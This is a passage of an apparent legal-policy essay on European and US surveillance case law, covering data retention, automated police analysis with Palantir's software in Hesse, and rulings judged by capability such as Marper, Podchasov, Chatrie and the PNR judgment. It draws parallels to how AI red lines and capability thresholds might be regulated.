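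Both readings seem right about different parts of the judgment. The principle did not change, but its practical effect did, because the police gained general storage of IP addresses for every offence in the criminal code. The protection therefore depends on whether the separation works. In 2022 the court had held that good access rules could not excuse the German law. An access rule only forbids people to draw the conclusion, whereas the technical barrier in the 2024 judgment is supposed to make drawing it impossible. A barrier that an administrator can quickly remove is closer to an access rule, which is presumably why the court asked for outside checks.

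The court is again considering how far the principle reaches, this time in a case on Belgium's retention law. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions do not bind the judges, gave his opinion on 3 September 2026. According to the CJEU's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he proposes that the reasoning about separation, already applied to IP addresses, should cover all traffic and location data. States could then store everyone's records for any purpose recognised by the EU's directive on electronic privacy, provided that the data were kept in watertight separation for the whole storage period and that this prevented anyone from drawing precise conclusions from them. The Belgian law would still fail because it requires no real separation and lets providers decide in part what to store and for how long.

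If the judges agree, the two rows of the table on other traffic and location data will need rewriting. They have good reason to hesitate, because separation prevents someone from combining different categories of data, but location data are revealing on their own. A month of positions from one phone shows where its owner sleeps and works, and perhaps where she prays. Her name is then easy to find, since few people share both her home and her workplace. In *SpaceNet*, the court treated four weeks of such data as too much.

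Anyone applying the 2024 ruling to AI would face the same difficulty. The counterpart of separation is a safeguard that leaves dangerous knowledge in a model but keeps users from reaching it. A developer who relied on the French case would have to meet the demanding standard of "watertight" separation by showing that the safeguard holds against a determined person.

### Counting all surveillance laws together

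In its 2010 judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) went beyond the law under review and wrote that the state must never keep a complete record of how citizens use their freedoms. The court counted this prohibition as part of Germany's constitutional identity, the core that the country must defend even against EU law. A programme to store all data that might someday help the police would be unconstitutional, however strict the rules on using the data.

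One retention law therefore affects whether the next is acceptable. Storing telecommunications data was tolerable only as an exception, and the court warned that this storage left parliament "considerably less leeway" for other collections without specific grounds, including those that originate in the EU. A database of car journeys that might be acceptable on its own could be unacceptable in a country that already keeps everyone's phone records.

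The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel, who had given the court expert evidence in the case, based a proposal on this passage in the same year. He argued that before parliament adopts a new surveillance power, it should add up all the existing ones and ask whether the total is still bearable. He called this an *Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*, roughly an overall account of surveillance. The coalition that governed Germany from 2021 promised such an account in its coalition agreement.

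There is no agreed unit for measuring the total amount of surveillance. Lawyers can count statutes, but a power that the police use twice a year adds less to the total than one they use every day. Poscher and colleagues at a Max Planck institute in Freiburg designed a "surveillance barometer", which combines how often authorities access a store of data with how serious each access is. The resulting number can track changes over time, but it does not show where the constitutional limit lies or which law must be removed once the total exceeds it. The newest law may be the least harmful, even though it is the obvious candidate for removal. No German court appears to have struck down a law because of the total alone.

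The idea behind the account is still sound. It applies the census argument about harmless facts to whole statutes. Several powers can each be acceptable alone but together produce the complete record that the constitution forbids. Rules for AI that test one capability at a time could similarly miss a danger that arises only when a system has several capabilities, each tolerable by itself.

### What governments did with the rulings

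National governments have complied unevenly. Mildebrath and González Vidal find that some member states have no retention duty, while others have kept or rebuilt something close to general storage.

France relies on the national security exception. According to research by Landerer, the French authorities have affirmed a threat continuously since 1994, so a measure meant for emergencies has become permanent. France's highest administrative and ordinary courts accepted this. Italy in effect keeps traffic data for 72 months for certain serious crimes. Belgium and Denmark passed laws that they describe as targeted, but EDRi considers them general retention "in disguise". Belgium selects districts by their rate of serious crime, and critics objected that the thresholds would cover almost the whole country. Some national authorities regard their regime as targeted merely because it limits the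 storage period. According to Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, this does not meet the CJEU's test.

EDRi's *Joint civil society response to the Commission's call for evidence* describes this as a rule of law crisis. Governments reply that targeted storage does not work, because nobody knows in advance who will commit a crime or where. In a 2025 Council of the EU survey, member states preferred to vary the types of data and the storage periods, and to put the safeguards on access. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, objects that good rules on access cannot make up for missing limits on storage, as the CJEU held in *SpaceNet*.

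Evidence of how much retention helps the police is limited. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that police forces could not supply reliable figures on how many cases the records had decided. The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged this gap in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024) but had "no doubt" that tracing telecommunications could matter greatly to the police. It still found that Slovenia's general retention had violated the right to private life. Mildebrath and González Vidal also describe a first academic study, published in 2026, which covers eleven member states between 2000 and 2019. It found that crime fell after a state introduced retention, but only after a year or more. The cause seems to have been deterrence, since the study does not attribute the fall to more arrests and prosecutions. If so, retention works partly by making people feel watched, which the German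 judges counted against it in 2010.

Whether the EU will adopt a new data retention law is uncertain. The European Commission planned to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly propose legislation by the middle of the year. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) reported in July that the Commission had not yet published the results and that at least one influential member state had reservations.

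The German government agreed in April 2026 to make providers store every user's IP address for three months, the newspaper taz reported. It sent a bill to parliament in June. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the federal states, welcomed the bill as a contribution to security. The bill is Germany's third attempt at data retention, after laws in 2007 and 2015, and is much narrower than both because it leaves out call records and location data.

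The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) follows the distinction of 2010. Investigators may not obtain the stored addresses through the ordinary power to collect traffic data, but they may ask the provider to look up who was using an address at a given time. For other traffic data, the bill introduces a quick freeze. If there are sufficient signs of a crime, a prosecutor can order a company to preserve the data of people connected with the crime, or with the place where it happened, for up to three months. A court can extend the order by up to three more.

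The Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) reports that experts at a committee hearing on 7 October differed widely on the plan to store IP addresses. Digitale Gesellschaft (2026), a Berlin campaign group, had objected to an earlier draft, arguing that storing IP addresses together with port numbers is still a serious interference. Port numbers distinguish customers who share one address, which makes identification more reliable.

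Much of the dispute is about the three-month storage period. The Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a statement by a small party that opposes all such storage, cites figures from the Federal Criminal Police Office on about 66,000 suspected cases of child abuse images. Investigators could have traced about 85% of these to a connection with 14 days of storage, and about 90% with 26 days. Storing data for the remaining two months could therefore make at most another 10% of cases traceable, though the police office cautions that the figures do not simply carry over to other crimes. At the hearing, Niko Härting of the German Bar Association said the government had chosen the period arbitrarily. The government bases the period on police experience and plans no separate evaluation.

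Other critics object to the access rules. The police can request a name without a judge's approval on an initial suspicion of any offence, even an insult. The intelligence services may also request names. In mid-November 2026 the bill was still before the Bundestag.

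## Automated police analysis: when drawing the inference is itself the intrusion

The police hold a great deal of data, such as criminal records, witness statements, accident reports and the contents of seized phones, and they obtained most of it lawfully. German constitutional law long focused on how the police got such data and what they later used it for. In three rulings between 2006 and 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court established that analysing lawfully held data can be a separate interference with fundamental rights. It can even be worse than the original collection, because it may produce knowledge about a person that nobody had before.

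### The search for sleepers after 11 September 2001

Some of the men behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 had lived in Germany, and the German police wanted to know whether others like them were still there. The forces of the *Länder*, Germany's sixteen federal states, used *Rasterfahndung*, or electronic profiling, a technique from the 1970s in which the police request personal records from other bodies and a computer picks out everyone who matches a set of criteria. In 2001 they looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and were born in, or nationals of, one of a list of mainly Muslim countries.

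In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, a Düsseldorf court ordered universities, registration offices and the national register of foreigners to hand over data on men in roughly that age range. They sent about 5.2 million records, of which 11,004 matched the criteria. The police deleted the rest by December. The Federal Criminal Police Office gathered about 32,000 records from across the country and compared them with other lists, including one of licensed pilots. The search had not exposed any "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until an attack, by the time the Federal Constitutional Court (2006) ruled on it.

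A Moroccan student at Duisburg University had challenged the order and lost twice in the ordinary courts. The Constitutional Court ruled in his favour but left the police statute in force. The statute allowed profiling only against a "present danger" to life, limb, liberty or the security of the state, and the ordinary courts had stretched this to cover the general possibility of attacks after 9/11. The Constitutional Court held that the police need at least a specific danger, meaning facts that make harm in the foreseeable future sufficiently likely in the particular case. A tense international situation would not meet this standard without further facts, such as signs that somebody was preparing an attack.

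As in the census judgment, much of the reasoning concerns linked data. The police combined names and addresses with religion, nationality and field of study to conclude that a man might be dangerous. They had no evidence against any of the 5.2 million. Because sleepers supposedly behave like everyone else, the police treated inconspicuous behaviour as suspicious, and a law-abiding student could do nothing to avoid suspicion. Anyone the computer selected was more likely to be investigated further. If the search became public, it could also reinforce prejudice against Muslims in general.

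Six judges supported this result and two opposed it. Justice Haas dissented, calling the interference minor because the state already held the data, neighbours could learn most of it by asking around, and a person is effectively anonymous among millions of records. This argument is fair for the records the computer discarded, and the majority itself based its finding of an interference on the roughly 11,000 men whose data the police later used. The argument is much weaker for those men, who ended up in a national database of possible terrorists.

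Haas also argued that the greater the possible damage, the less certainty the police should need. The majority accepted this sliding scale up to a point, but held that the police must always have specific facts, however terrible the threat. Advocates of AI red lines face a similar problem, because they usually fear an enormous harm whose probability nobody can state. However, the majority was limiting what the police may do to people who have given no cause for suspicion. It did not decide how certain a state must be before restricting someone who is building something dangerous.

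### Data mining in the counter-terrorism database

In 2001 the police had to obtain the data from outside, so the transfer was an obvious interference. A ruling of 10 November 2020 dealt more directly with the inference itself, because the authorities already shared the data.

Germany's police and intelligence services share a counter-terrorism database. In a normal search, an officer sees basic details such as a name and date of birth, then asks the agency that made the entry for more. From 2015, a new clause permitted "extended use". Analysts could search the entries together, including bank details, marital status and ethnicity, for connections between people, groups, objects and events, and could run statistics on the data.

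In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed a clause that allowed a typical form of data mining. The court found that both the further use of previously separate data and the new intelligence made possible by the analysis interfered with fundamental rights. A single connection can raise a suspicion and prompt another search, which can lead to action against someone. No authority had used the clause yet, but the court heard the complaint because authorities could start at any time without the complainant finding out.

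The court set a separate threshold for each purpose. To prevent an attack, the authorities need an identifiable danger, meaning specific facts that point to a foreseeable kind of harm and to particular people involved in it. Intelligence analysts must be investigating a specific group or activity and be able to foresee what kind of incident might occur and roughly when. Prosecutors need a suspicion based on concrete facts. The court upheld the provisions on intelligence work and prevention by reading them strictly. It voided only the provision on prosecution, which required only that the analysis be necessary in the individual case. Fighting terrorism is among the weightiest aims, so that provision failed solely because it lacked an adequate threshold.

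Part of the court's concern applied only to this database. German intelligence services may collect data on weaker grounds than the police because they cannot arrest anyone. A shared database could therefore let the police benefit from surveillance that they could not lawfully have carried out themselves. Because ordinary police files don't raise this problem, it was still uncertain how strictly the court would treat their analysis.

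### Palantir's software in Hesse

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. A year later, the state parliament passed a law to cover its use. Hamburg adopted nearly the same law in 2019 but had never used it. The Hessian government argued that police data was scattered across incompatible systems, so officers missed signs of serious crimes. It cited the neo-Nazi group NSU, whose murders had exposed how poorly authorities shared information.

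The platform automatically drew on three police databases, one for law enforcement, one for preventive work and one for managing all cases. It also used telephone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and the police's internal messages. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access to the platform, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of these the aim was to avert a danger, and the other 12,000 were precautionary analyses to prevent serious crimes. The court reviewed only the provision that allowed the precautionary analyses, because the complainants had not argued their other objections in enough detail.

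The case management system supplied much of the data. It contained complaints, reports and notes about everyone the police had dealt with, including witnesses and people in road accidents. If Nora Brandt from the earlier examples had seen a collision and given a statement, she would be in it. At the hearing, the Hessian interior ministry said that nobody in the system was "uninvolved", since the police had documented something about each of them. It added that one could never rule out that an entry might help prevent a crime.

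Phone data could bring in even more bystanders. A radio cell query, which lists the phones that connected to a particular mast, returns about 100,000 entries, and the Hessian police had access to two years of these results. The ministry said it kept this data out of the precautionary analyses, but the judges noted that the law did not clearly require this.

### Why purpose limitation no longer sufficed

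Until then, the main control on reusing police data had been purpose limitation. The authority that collected the data may reuse it for the same task and to protect the same interests, without a new danger or suspicion. Officers who investigated one gang of burglars may open the old file when they pursue another. For a different purpose, the court asks whether the police could lawfully have collected the data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. Police may not use a phone tap from a kidnapping case to solve a bicycle theft, because no judge could have ordered a tap for a bicycle theft. The data must also provide a specific lead. Stricter rules apply to recordings from bugged homes and data from secretly searched computers.

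These rules date from when people read the files. A detective can compare perhaps a few dozen files in a week and drops unpromising lines of inquiry, so the effort required protected people on the margins of a case. Legislators never wrote that limit into a statute because they had not needed to.

Software removes the practical limits of manual searching. The court observed that automated analysis is meant to do this, and called the aim legitimate because it makes the police more effective. But the software also lets them assemble profiles of people's movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search could have produced. It can reveal connections in existing data that nobody had seen, and by adding assumptions about the people around someone, it can come close to a full profile of that person. The court therefore held that purpose limitation alone may be too weak, and that the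 new knowledge needs its own justification.

Purpose limitation had also failed in practice. Once data from many sources are pooled, nobody can tell what the police may use an entry for unless it is labelled. The law required labels but allowed broad exceptions, and everyone at the hearing agreed that the police were not labelling the data. Hamburg's lawyer even suggested that its analysis clause might be exempt from purpose limitation altogether.

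On this reasoning, everyone whose data the software processes suffers an interference, including people who never appear in the results. The court was less cautious here than in 2006, when it concentrated on the men the computer selected. It conceded that the interference is slighter if the computer checks a record within seconds and finds no match, and the police take no further action.

### What makes an analysis severe

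The court declined to apply one standard to both a program that looks up a number plate and one that predicts crimes, since they have little in common. How intrusive an analysis is depends mainly on the data it uses and the methods the police are allowed to use.

The intrusion is more severe when police analyze more data, especially sensitive data and data about people who gave them no cause for suspicion. A parliament can make it less severe by excluding material from intelligence services or social networks, or biometric data such as fingerprints. It can also restrict the pool to suspects and their close contacts, set deletion periods, or require officers to add files by hand for each case. Limiting access to a few qualified people also helps, since they will probably run fewer searches.

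The least intrusive method is a comparison, in which an officer enters a name and the computer shows where it occurs. An analysis becomes more intrusive the less the officer has to specify. In the most intrusive form, the police enter no name, and the software looks for statistical oddities in the pooled data and links them to further data. The police had no reason to look at a person beforehand, because the analysis itself produces the first connection between that person and a crime. The court held that the police may not search large amounts of personal data in this way unless they have specific grounds in the individual case or the law restricts the method.

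How severe the intrusion is also depends on what the analysis produces. A map of dangerous places usually intrudes less than a finding about a named person. Machine ratings of how dangerous someone is, which the court mentioned as a form of predictive policing, are especially intrusive. A law can offset some of the intrusion by restricting what officers may do with a result.

Complex software also makes mistakes that are hard to find. If nobody can follow how a program connected Brandt with a crime, neither she nor a data protection officer can show that the connection is wrong. The court accepted that automation may prevent some discrimination, but it also saw a danger of amplifying it. *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, by GFF, the German civil rights organisation that helped to bring the complaints, explains one way this could happen. If the police already stop members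 of a minority more often, they appear in the files more often, and the software will tend to direct the next investigation at them. The judges had further reservations about self-learning systems.

### Three levels of justification, and one police query

The court tied these factors to the conditions under which the police may run an analysis.

| Severity | What the law must require |
| --- | --- |
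| Serious interference | An identifiable danger and a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious interference | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a lower threshold |
| No separate interference | Purpose limitation |

Suppose a gang is blowing up cash machines. A witness has noted a van's number plate, and a detective asks the software who is connected to the van. Whether she may ask this depends on how much analysis her state's police law allows the software to do to answer her.

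Under a narrow law, the software may compare the plate only with the police's own files on similar explosions. It finds that officers stopped the van in May and wrote down the driver's name. A clerk could have found the same note in a few days, so the analysis adds no interference of its own. The detective only has to respect the purpose for which her colleagues created the files.

A broader law lets the software take the driver's known associates, compare them with the files on suspects in a fixed number of steps, and draw a diagram of eleven people. It excludes witnesses and phone data and does not rate anyone. This would probably be a less serious interference. The detective may go ahead if specific facts suggest that the driver and his associates are preparing another explosion. This applies even if the explosion would only destroy property, provided the crime is substantial. If her indications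 are weaker, the law must reserve the tool for protecting interests such as life, which she could argue are at risk because families sleep above some of the banks.

Under a law as open as Hesse's, the software could search everything the police have and rank people by their likely involvement. Brandt comes fourth because her phone connected to masts near two of the explosions and she once witnessed an accident involving the van. She has done nothing, and her phone was near the explosions only because she rents a flat in town, but an officer may now watch her home. This search should require both conditions. The detective must have specific facts showing what kind of attack is coming, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is involved, beyond the general knowledge that such gangs usually strike again. The attack must also endanger people, not just cash.

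The strict threshold doesn't suit an open search well, because the police must already know enough about the people involved to aim the measure mostly at them. A search like the one that found Brandt is attractive because it may turn up suspects nobody had thought of. If courts apply the condition literally, powerful software will help the police follow leads but rarely find new ones. The judges may have intended this, since they objected in 2006 to looking for suspects among people without any sign of guilt.

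The lowest level reuses the argument from the 1969 microcensus order that officials could have found out the answers anyway. The 2023 version is better because it applies only if the police could realistically have obtained the same insight without the software. That excludes insights that would have taken decades of manual work.

The court did not say exactly where one level ends and the next begins. A parliament can see that leaving out phone data helps, but not whether it helps enough, and it may find out only when somebody sues. The scale is also closer to a capability threshold, a level of AI capability that triggers extra safeguards, than to a red line. The police need better reasons to use a more powerful analysis, but they could still use even the most powerful kind in Hesse's law against a grave enough danger.

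### Why the two laws failed

Hesse and Hamburg had put almost no limits on the data or the methods, so the court applied the strict standard. It found that the police could "create comprehensive profiles of persons, groups and circles with a single click". Both laws let them do so in any "justified individual case" where an analysis was necessary to prevent a crime on a long statutory list. Some of these crimes consist only of preparing another crime, so the police could run an analysis well before anyone was in danger.

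Hesse defended the phrase by describing what its officers did in practice. Before each analysis, they checked that facts suggested a listed crime had taken place and that similar crimes were likely to follow. The court thought this practice narrowed the power. However, it also learned that the police assumed for whole categories of crime that another offence was always imminent, and that they treated all the data in the platform as suitable for every case. In any event, the practice was not aimed at an identifiable danger, and none of it was in the statute.

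Hamburg had tried to rule out the more ambitious techniques by changing the words "data analysis" to "data interpretation". The judges saw no significant difference. They assessed both laws by what the wording allowed, including features that were not yet technically possible.

### What parliament must write itself

The court did not insist on an identifiable danger in every case. A parliament may let the police analyse data earlier if it makes the analysis substantially milder, but it must put the basic restrictions into the statute:

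- which databases may go into the platform, and how far the software may import them automatically
- who may use the platform and on what grounds, unless the law restricts the data very tightly from the start
- a ban on using data from bugged homes and secretly searched computers for precautionary analysis, and safeguards that identify data from other serious intrusions before the analysis begins
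- limits on how many steps the software may take without a person, and an explicit exclusion of self-learning systems
- any further limits that are supposed to make the analysis milder, such as a ban on rating individuals

Ministries and police forces may settle technical details, which change too often for legislation, but they must then write general rules, document them and publish them. The court required this because people who never learn that the police have analysed their data do not go to court, so judges do not get the disputes through which they normally make a vague power more precise over time. Published rules at least give data protection officers something to check.

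This part of the judgment matters for AI governance because much of the restraint on AI systems consists of companies' own policies. Hesse had also trained its officers, given them different access rights and checked each case, but the court refused to count most of this because the law did not oblige the police to continue. The parallel is incomplete because the rule that only a statute can authorise an interference applies to the state, so a company does not need one to build a model.

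### The interim order

The Federal Constitutional Court struck down Hamburg's provision, which the police there had never used, with immediate effect. Hesse's police used theirs thousands of times a year, so the court left it in force until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. In the meantime, the police could use it only if specific facts suggested that somebody had committed a particularly serious crime, from a shorter list than the one in the statute. The circumstances also had to make it likely that similar crimes would follow and endanger life, limb or the security of the state.

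For each analysis, an officer had to explain in writing why these conditions applied and why the data were suitable. The police could not use anything from phone taps, traffic data, bugged homes, computer searches, long-term observation, undercover officers or informants. Much of this followed Hesse's practice, with stricter limits. The court said the state did not have to copy these rules into its new law.

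So the police kept Gotham throughout. The provision on averting dangers, which accounted for the other 2,000 cases a year, also remained in force, because the court had not reviewed it.

### A wave of new laws

Bäuerle (2026) writes in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on how security authorities handle information, the court likewise required changes to make the law proportionate and did not reject the instrument altogether. That record counts against treating this case law as a precedent for banning a technology outright.

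Legislators may also have learned from it that they have little to lose by writing a broad power, since a state can expect to use the power for several years, lose part of it in court and then try again. Bäuerle reports that after the 2023 judgment, the federal government and the states began a wave of legislation to permit automated analysis.

Hesse passed its new provision in 2023. GFF filed another complaint in June 2024, arguing that the state had again left essential rules to the police. The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association, submitted an opinion on the case in March 2026, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026). The opinion addresses the vague wording on methods, the difficulty of auditing the software and the state's dependence on its supplier. It also discusses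 the overall account of surveillance that Roßnagel proposed after the 2010 retention judgment.

Bavaria's police used VeRA, their version of Gotham, for at least a year without any legal basis, according to GFF. The state has since created one, which GFF challenged in July 2025, arguing in part that parliament had not regulated the essentials itself or clearly enough (GFF 2025). One objection is that the law refers to rules made by other legislatures, which can make it hard to work out what the police may do.

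In North Rhine-Westphalia, a complaint had been pending since October 2022. The state amended its law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear the case. The police there may still use Gotham, but the court has not found the amended law constitutional or reviewed it in full.

Other states want the same power. In October 2025, the interior committee of Baden-Württemberg's parliament recommended passing a law to introduce automated analysis (Landtag Baden-Württemberg, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses des Inneren, für Digitalisierung und Kommunen*, 2025). The federal justice and interior ministries presented drafts in April 2026. Rohrbach writes in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (2026) that the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police are to receive the power too. Rohrbach objects that the bills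 do nothing to stop officers from searching everyone's data to find one suspect, and that they don't specify how to prevent discrimination, keep people in control or give those affected a remedy in court.

The debate had mostly ignored the intelligence services. Before the intelligence reform of autumn 2026, the think tank interface criticised the services for expanding their automated analysis over more than ten years without specific statutory rules. It considered this a breach of the constitutional minimum the court set out in 2023.

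Scholars disagree more about what is wrong with the new police laws than about whether they are too broad. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislators use so little of the court's detailed advice. They think choosing which databases an analysis can draw on is a particularly good way to control how intrusive it is, and this needs no new technology.

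Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to an earlier step, in which the police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search. Botta considers this merger a serious interference in itself and argues that the laws are unconstitutional because they set neither a storage period nor a threshold for adding someone's data. If the court agreed, strict conditions for searching would no longer be enough to make a law constitutional if it let the police add everybody's data to the pool. The EU Court of Justice had taken a similar view of phone records in *SpaceNet*.

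The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024) reports a later judgment, of 1 October 2024, that found some of the office's powers to collect and retain data partly unconstitutional. That judgment did not deal with analysis platforms. The court seems to have issued no newer ruling on automated analysis, and the complaints against Hesse and Bavaria still appear to be pending.

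When the court decides the pending cases, it may have to say whether the existing safeguards are adequate for self-learning systems, and whether parliament must restrict data and methods even when it requires an identifiable danger. The court left both questions open in 2023. *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act will usually class these tools as high-risk, but that many of the constitutional limits are still unsettled.

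In *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026), Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, goes beyond better thresholds and calls for clear red lines for police analysis, along with open systems that independent experts can inspect and that are subject only to European law. He is concerned partly that such software shifts power from citizens to the state, and from the state to the company that supplies it. The court's three levels largely leave out the second shift, since they measure how an analysis affects the people in the data.

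## Judging a system by what it can do

Courts usually review what officials have done. In its 2023 ruling on police software, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also considered what officials might do later, including with features that no software yet offered. Judges in Strasbourg, Washington, Luxembourg and Paris have similarly considered more than actual use. Of all the case law on surveillance and inference, these decisions come closest to a rule about capabilities.

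### Future software under an old law

One argument for the police-software laws was that the technology did not allow unlimited analysis. The court did not examine whether this was true. It held that the severity of an interference depends on what the law permits, even if the police would need better technology to do all of it.

This makes sense for software, because the supplier can keep changing the product while the law stays the same for years. Suppose a 2028 update scores how likely each person in the police files is to commit a burglary. Hesse's old law would have let officers switch it on the same day without asking parliament, and the court assessed the law as if that update already existed.

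The approach can seem unfair to a police force that uses a broad power cautiously, but parliament can easily avoid the problem by excluding such scores in the statute.

### DNA samples and what science may find in them

The European Court of Human Rights had reasoned in a similar way in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). Police in England and Wales could indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA of people arrested for all but minor offences, even after an acquittal. S. was eleven when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a charge that Michael Marper had harassed his partner. Both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA, and the police refused.

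The British government argued that storage had no real effect on either of them unless a later crime-scene sample matched. The court disagreed. A cell sample contains a person's whole genetic code, and the court accepted that, with genetics and computing advancing so fast, people could reasonably worry about what a stored sample might one day reveal. A DNA profile is only a string of numbers derived from the sample, but the police could already use profiles to look for an unknown offender's relatives and to draw conclusions about ethnic origin. Because such inferences were possible, storing a profile interfered with private life, however rarely the police drew them.

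The government could still try to justify the interference, but it failed because the police kept the material regardless of the person's age, the offence or the outcome of the case. The judges did not object to a DNA database as such. Parliament later required the police to destroy samples, normally within six months, and to delete most profiles of people without a conviction, but the database and the laboratory methods remained lawful.

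### A back door for everyone

*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) concerned a capability that a state wanted a company to create. In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this for its "secret chats", which only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt, without weakening encryption for all its users. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights after the Russian courts rejected his challenge.

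The European Court of Human Rights considered the effect on all users, not only the six suspects. A back door would make it technically possible to read everyone's messages, and criminals might find and use it too. The judges held that a duty to decrypt such chats was disproportionate. Russian law also made companies store all users' messages and gave the FSB direct access to them without adequate safeguards. The court found that these rules together impaired the very essence of the right to private life.

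The judges in *Podchasov* assessed a technical measure by its effect on everybody, because no legal limit could have confined the weakness in the encryption to six people. Advocates of AI red lines make a similar claim about dangerous models, which a developer cannot recall once anyone can download them. But strong encryption is also a capability that terrorists use, and the court protected it even though the state had cited a grave danger. The case would therefore also help a developer who objects that a ban takes a useful tool away from everyone because of what a few people might do with it.

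### From radio beepers to geofences

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant from a judge to use a method that counts as a "search", but the amendment does not restrict their use of methods that don't.

The US Supreme Court has sometimes waited for a technology to arrive before ruling on it and sometimes anticipated it. In *Knotts* (1983), it let police use a radio beeper to follow a car without a warrant, and left more powerful tracking for a later case. In *Kyllo* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon to look for lamps used to grow cannabis indoors. The device showed only that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. Five justices still called this a search, partly because more sophisticated devices were already in development. Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, wanted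 to judge the crude device actually used and leave future ones to legislators.

The *Kyllo* rule would be an unreliable basis for AI red lines because the majority limited it to devices that the public does not generally use. Under that test, a capability could lose its constitutional significance by becoming common.

In *Carpenter* (2018), police obtained a week of location records from the phone company of a man suspected of robbing electronics shops. The court held that this was a search. It was concerned that such records exist for everybody, so police can pick a person today and reconstruct where that person went long before anyone suspected them.

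The US Supreme Court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which dealt with a geofence warrant, an order for a company to hand over data on phones that were near a crime scene. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. Police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union, and Google supplied location data, without names, on 19 users who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. Officers narrowed the list to nine people and then to three, and Google disclosed the names of those three, including Okello Chatrie.

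The government argued that two hours of a person's movements reveal little about them. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She added that the police could pick those two hours from a record of all a user's movements, which gave the government a "virtual panopticon". She wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds", since an officer cannot know the result in advance.

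Justice Alito's dissent stressed that this warrant covered a short period and centred on a public place. The majority replied that if there had been no search, the police would not have needed a warrant and could have asked for data without limit. The German court had likewise refused to count Hesse's restraint in its favour when the law did not require that restraint.

The practical result was modest. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and rested on probable cause. If the warrant was valid, police can use the method again with similar warrants.

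Google has meanwhile removed the capability itself. Since July 2025 it has stored location histories on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. This is more like a capability red line than anything in the judgment, because Google can no longer hand over the data, even if a judge has a very good reason to order it.

### The passenger data ruling

In all these cases, the legal requirements were stricter because of what the technology could do. For certain tasks, courts in Luxembourg, Paris and Karlsruhe have also ruled out software that can change its own rules.

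The EU's 2016 directive on passenger name records (PNR) requires airlines to send booking data to a national police unit, which compares them with databases such as lists of wanted people. The unit may also check the data against "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify unknown suspects. In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Janneke Gerards quotes the European Commission's example of passengers who fly on a known drug route, buy the ticket at the last moment and pay in cash.

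A Belgian human rights group challenged the system. In *Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. One of its concerns was the error rate. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024) reports that about five in six of the people identified by automated matching in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. An official must therefore check each match before the unit passes it on, and the official's conclusion takes priority over the automated result.

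In paragraph 194 of the judgment, the court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out AI in self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. Paragraph 195 adds that AI can be so opaque that nobody can tell why a program flagged a particular passenger. The official then has nothing to check, and the passenger cannot challenge the match in court.

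Because the court wrote "capable", a state could not defend such a system by showing that it had never changed its criteria. In this respect the ruling is worded like a capability rule, but it covers only passenger screening under one directive.

### The French and German versions

France's Constitutional Council had set a similar limit four years earlier. Its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) concerned a law that let public authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that a self-learning algorithm can revise the rules it applies. They argued that the administration would then not know which rules it had followed and would have handed its rule-making power to the software.

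The Council upheld the law because the law only allowed authorities to apply rules and criteria that they had defined in advance. It added that an authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm if trade secrets prevent it from disclosing how the algorithm works. The Council did not stop officials from using self-revising algorithms as an aid when they make the decision themselves.

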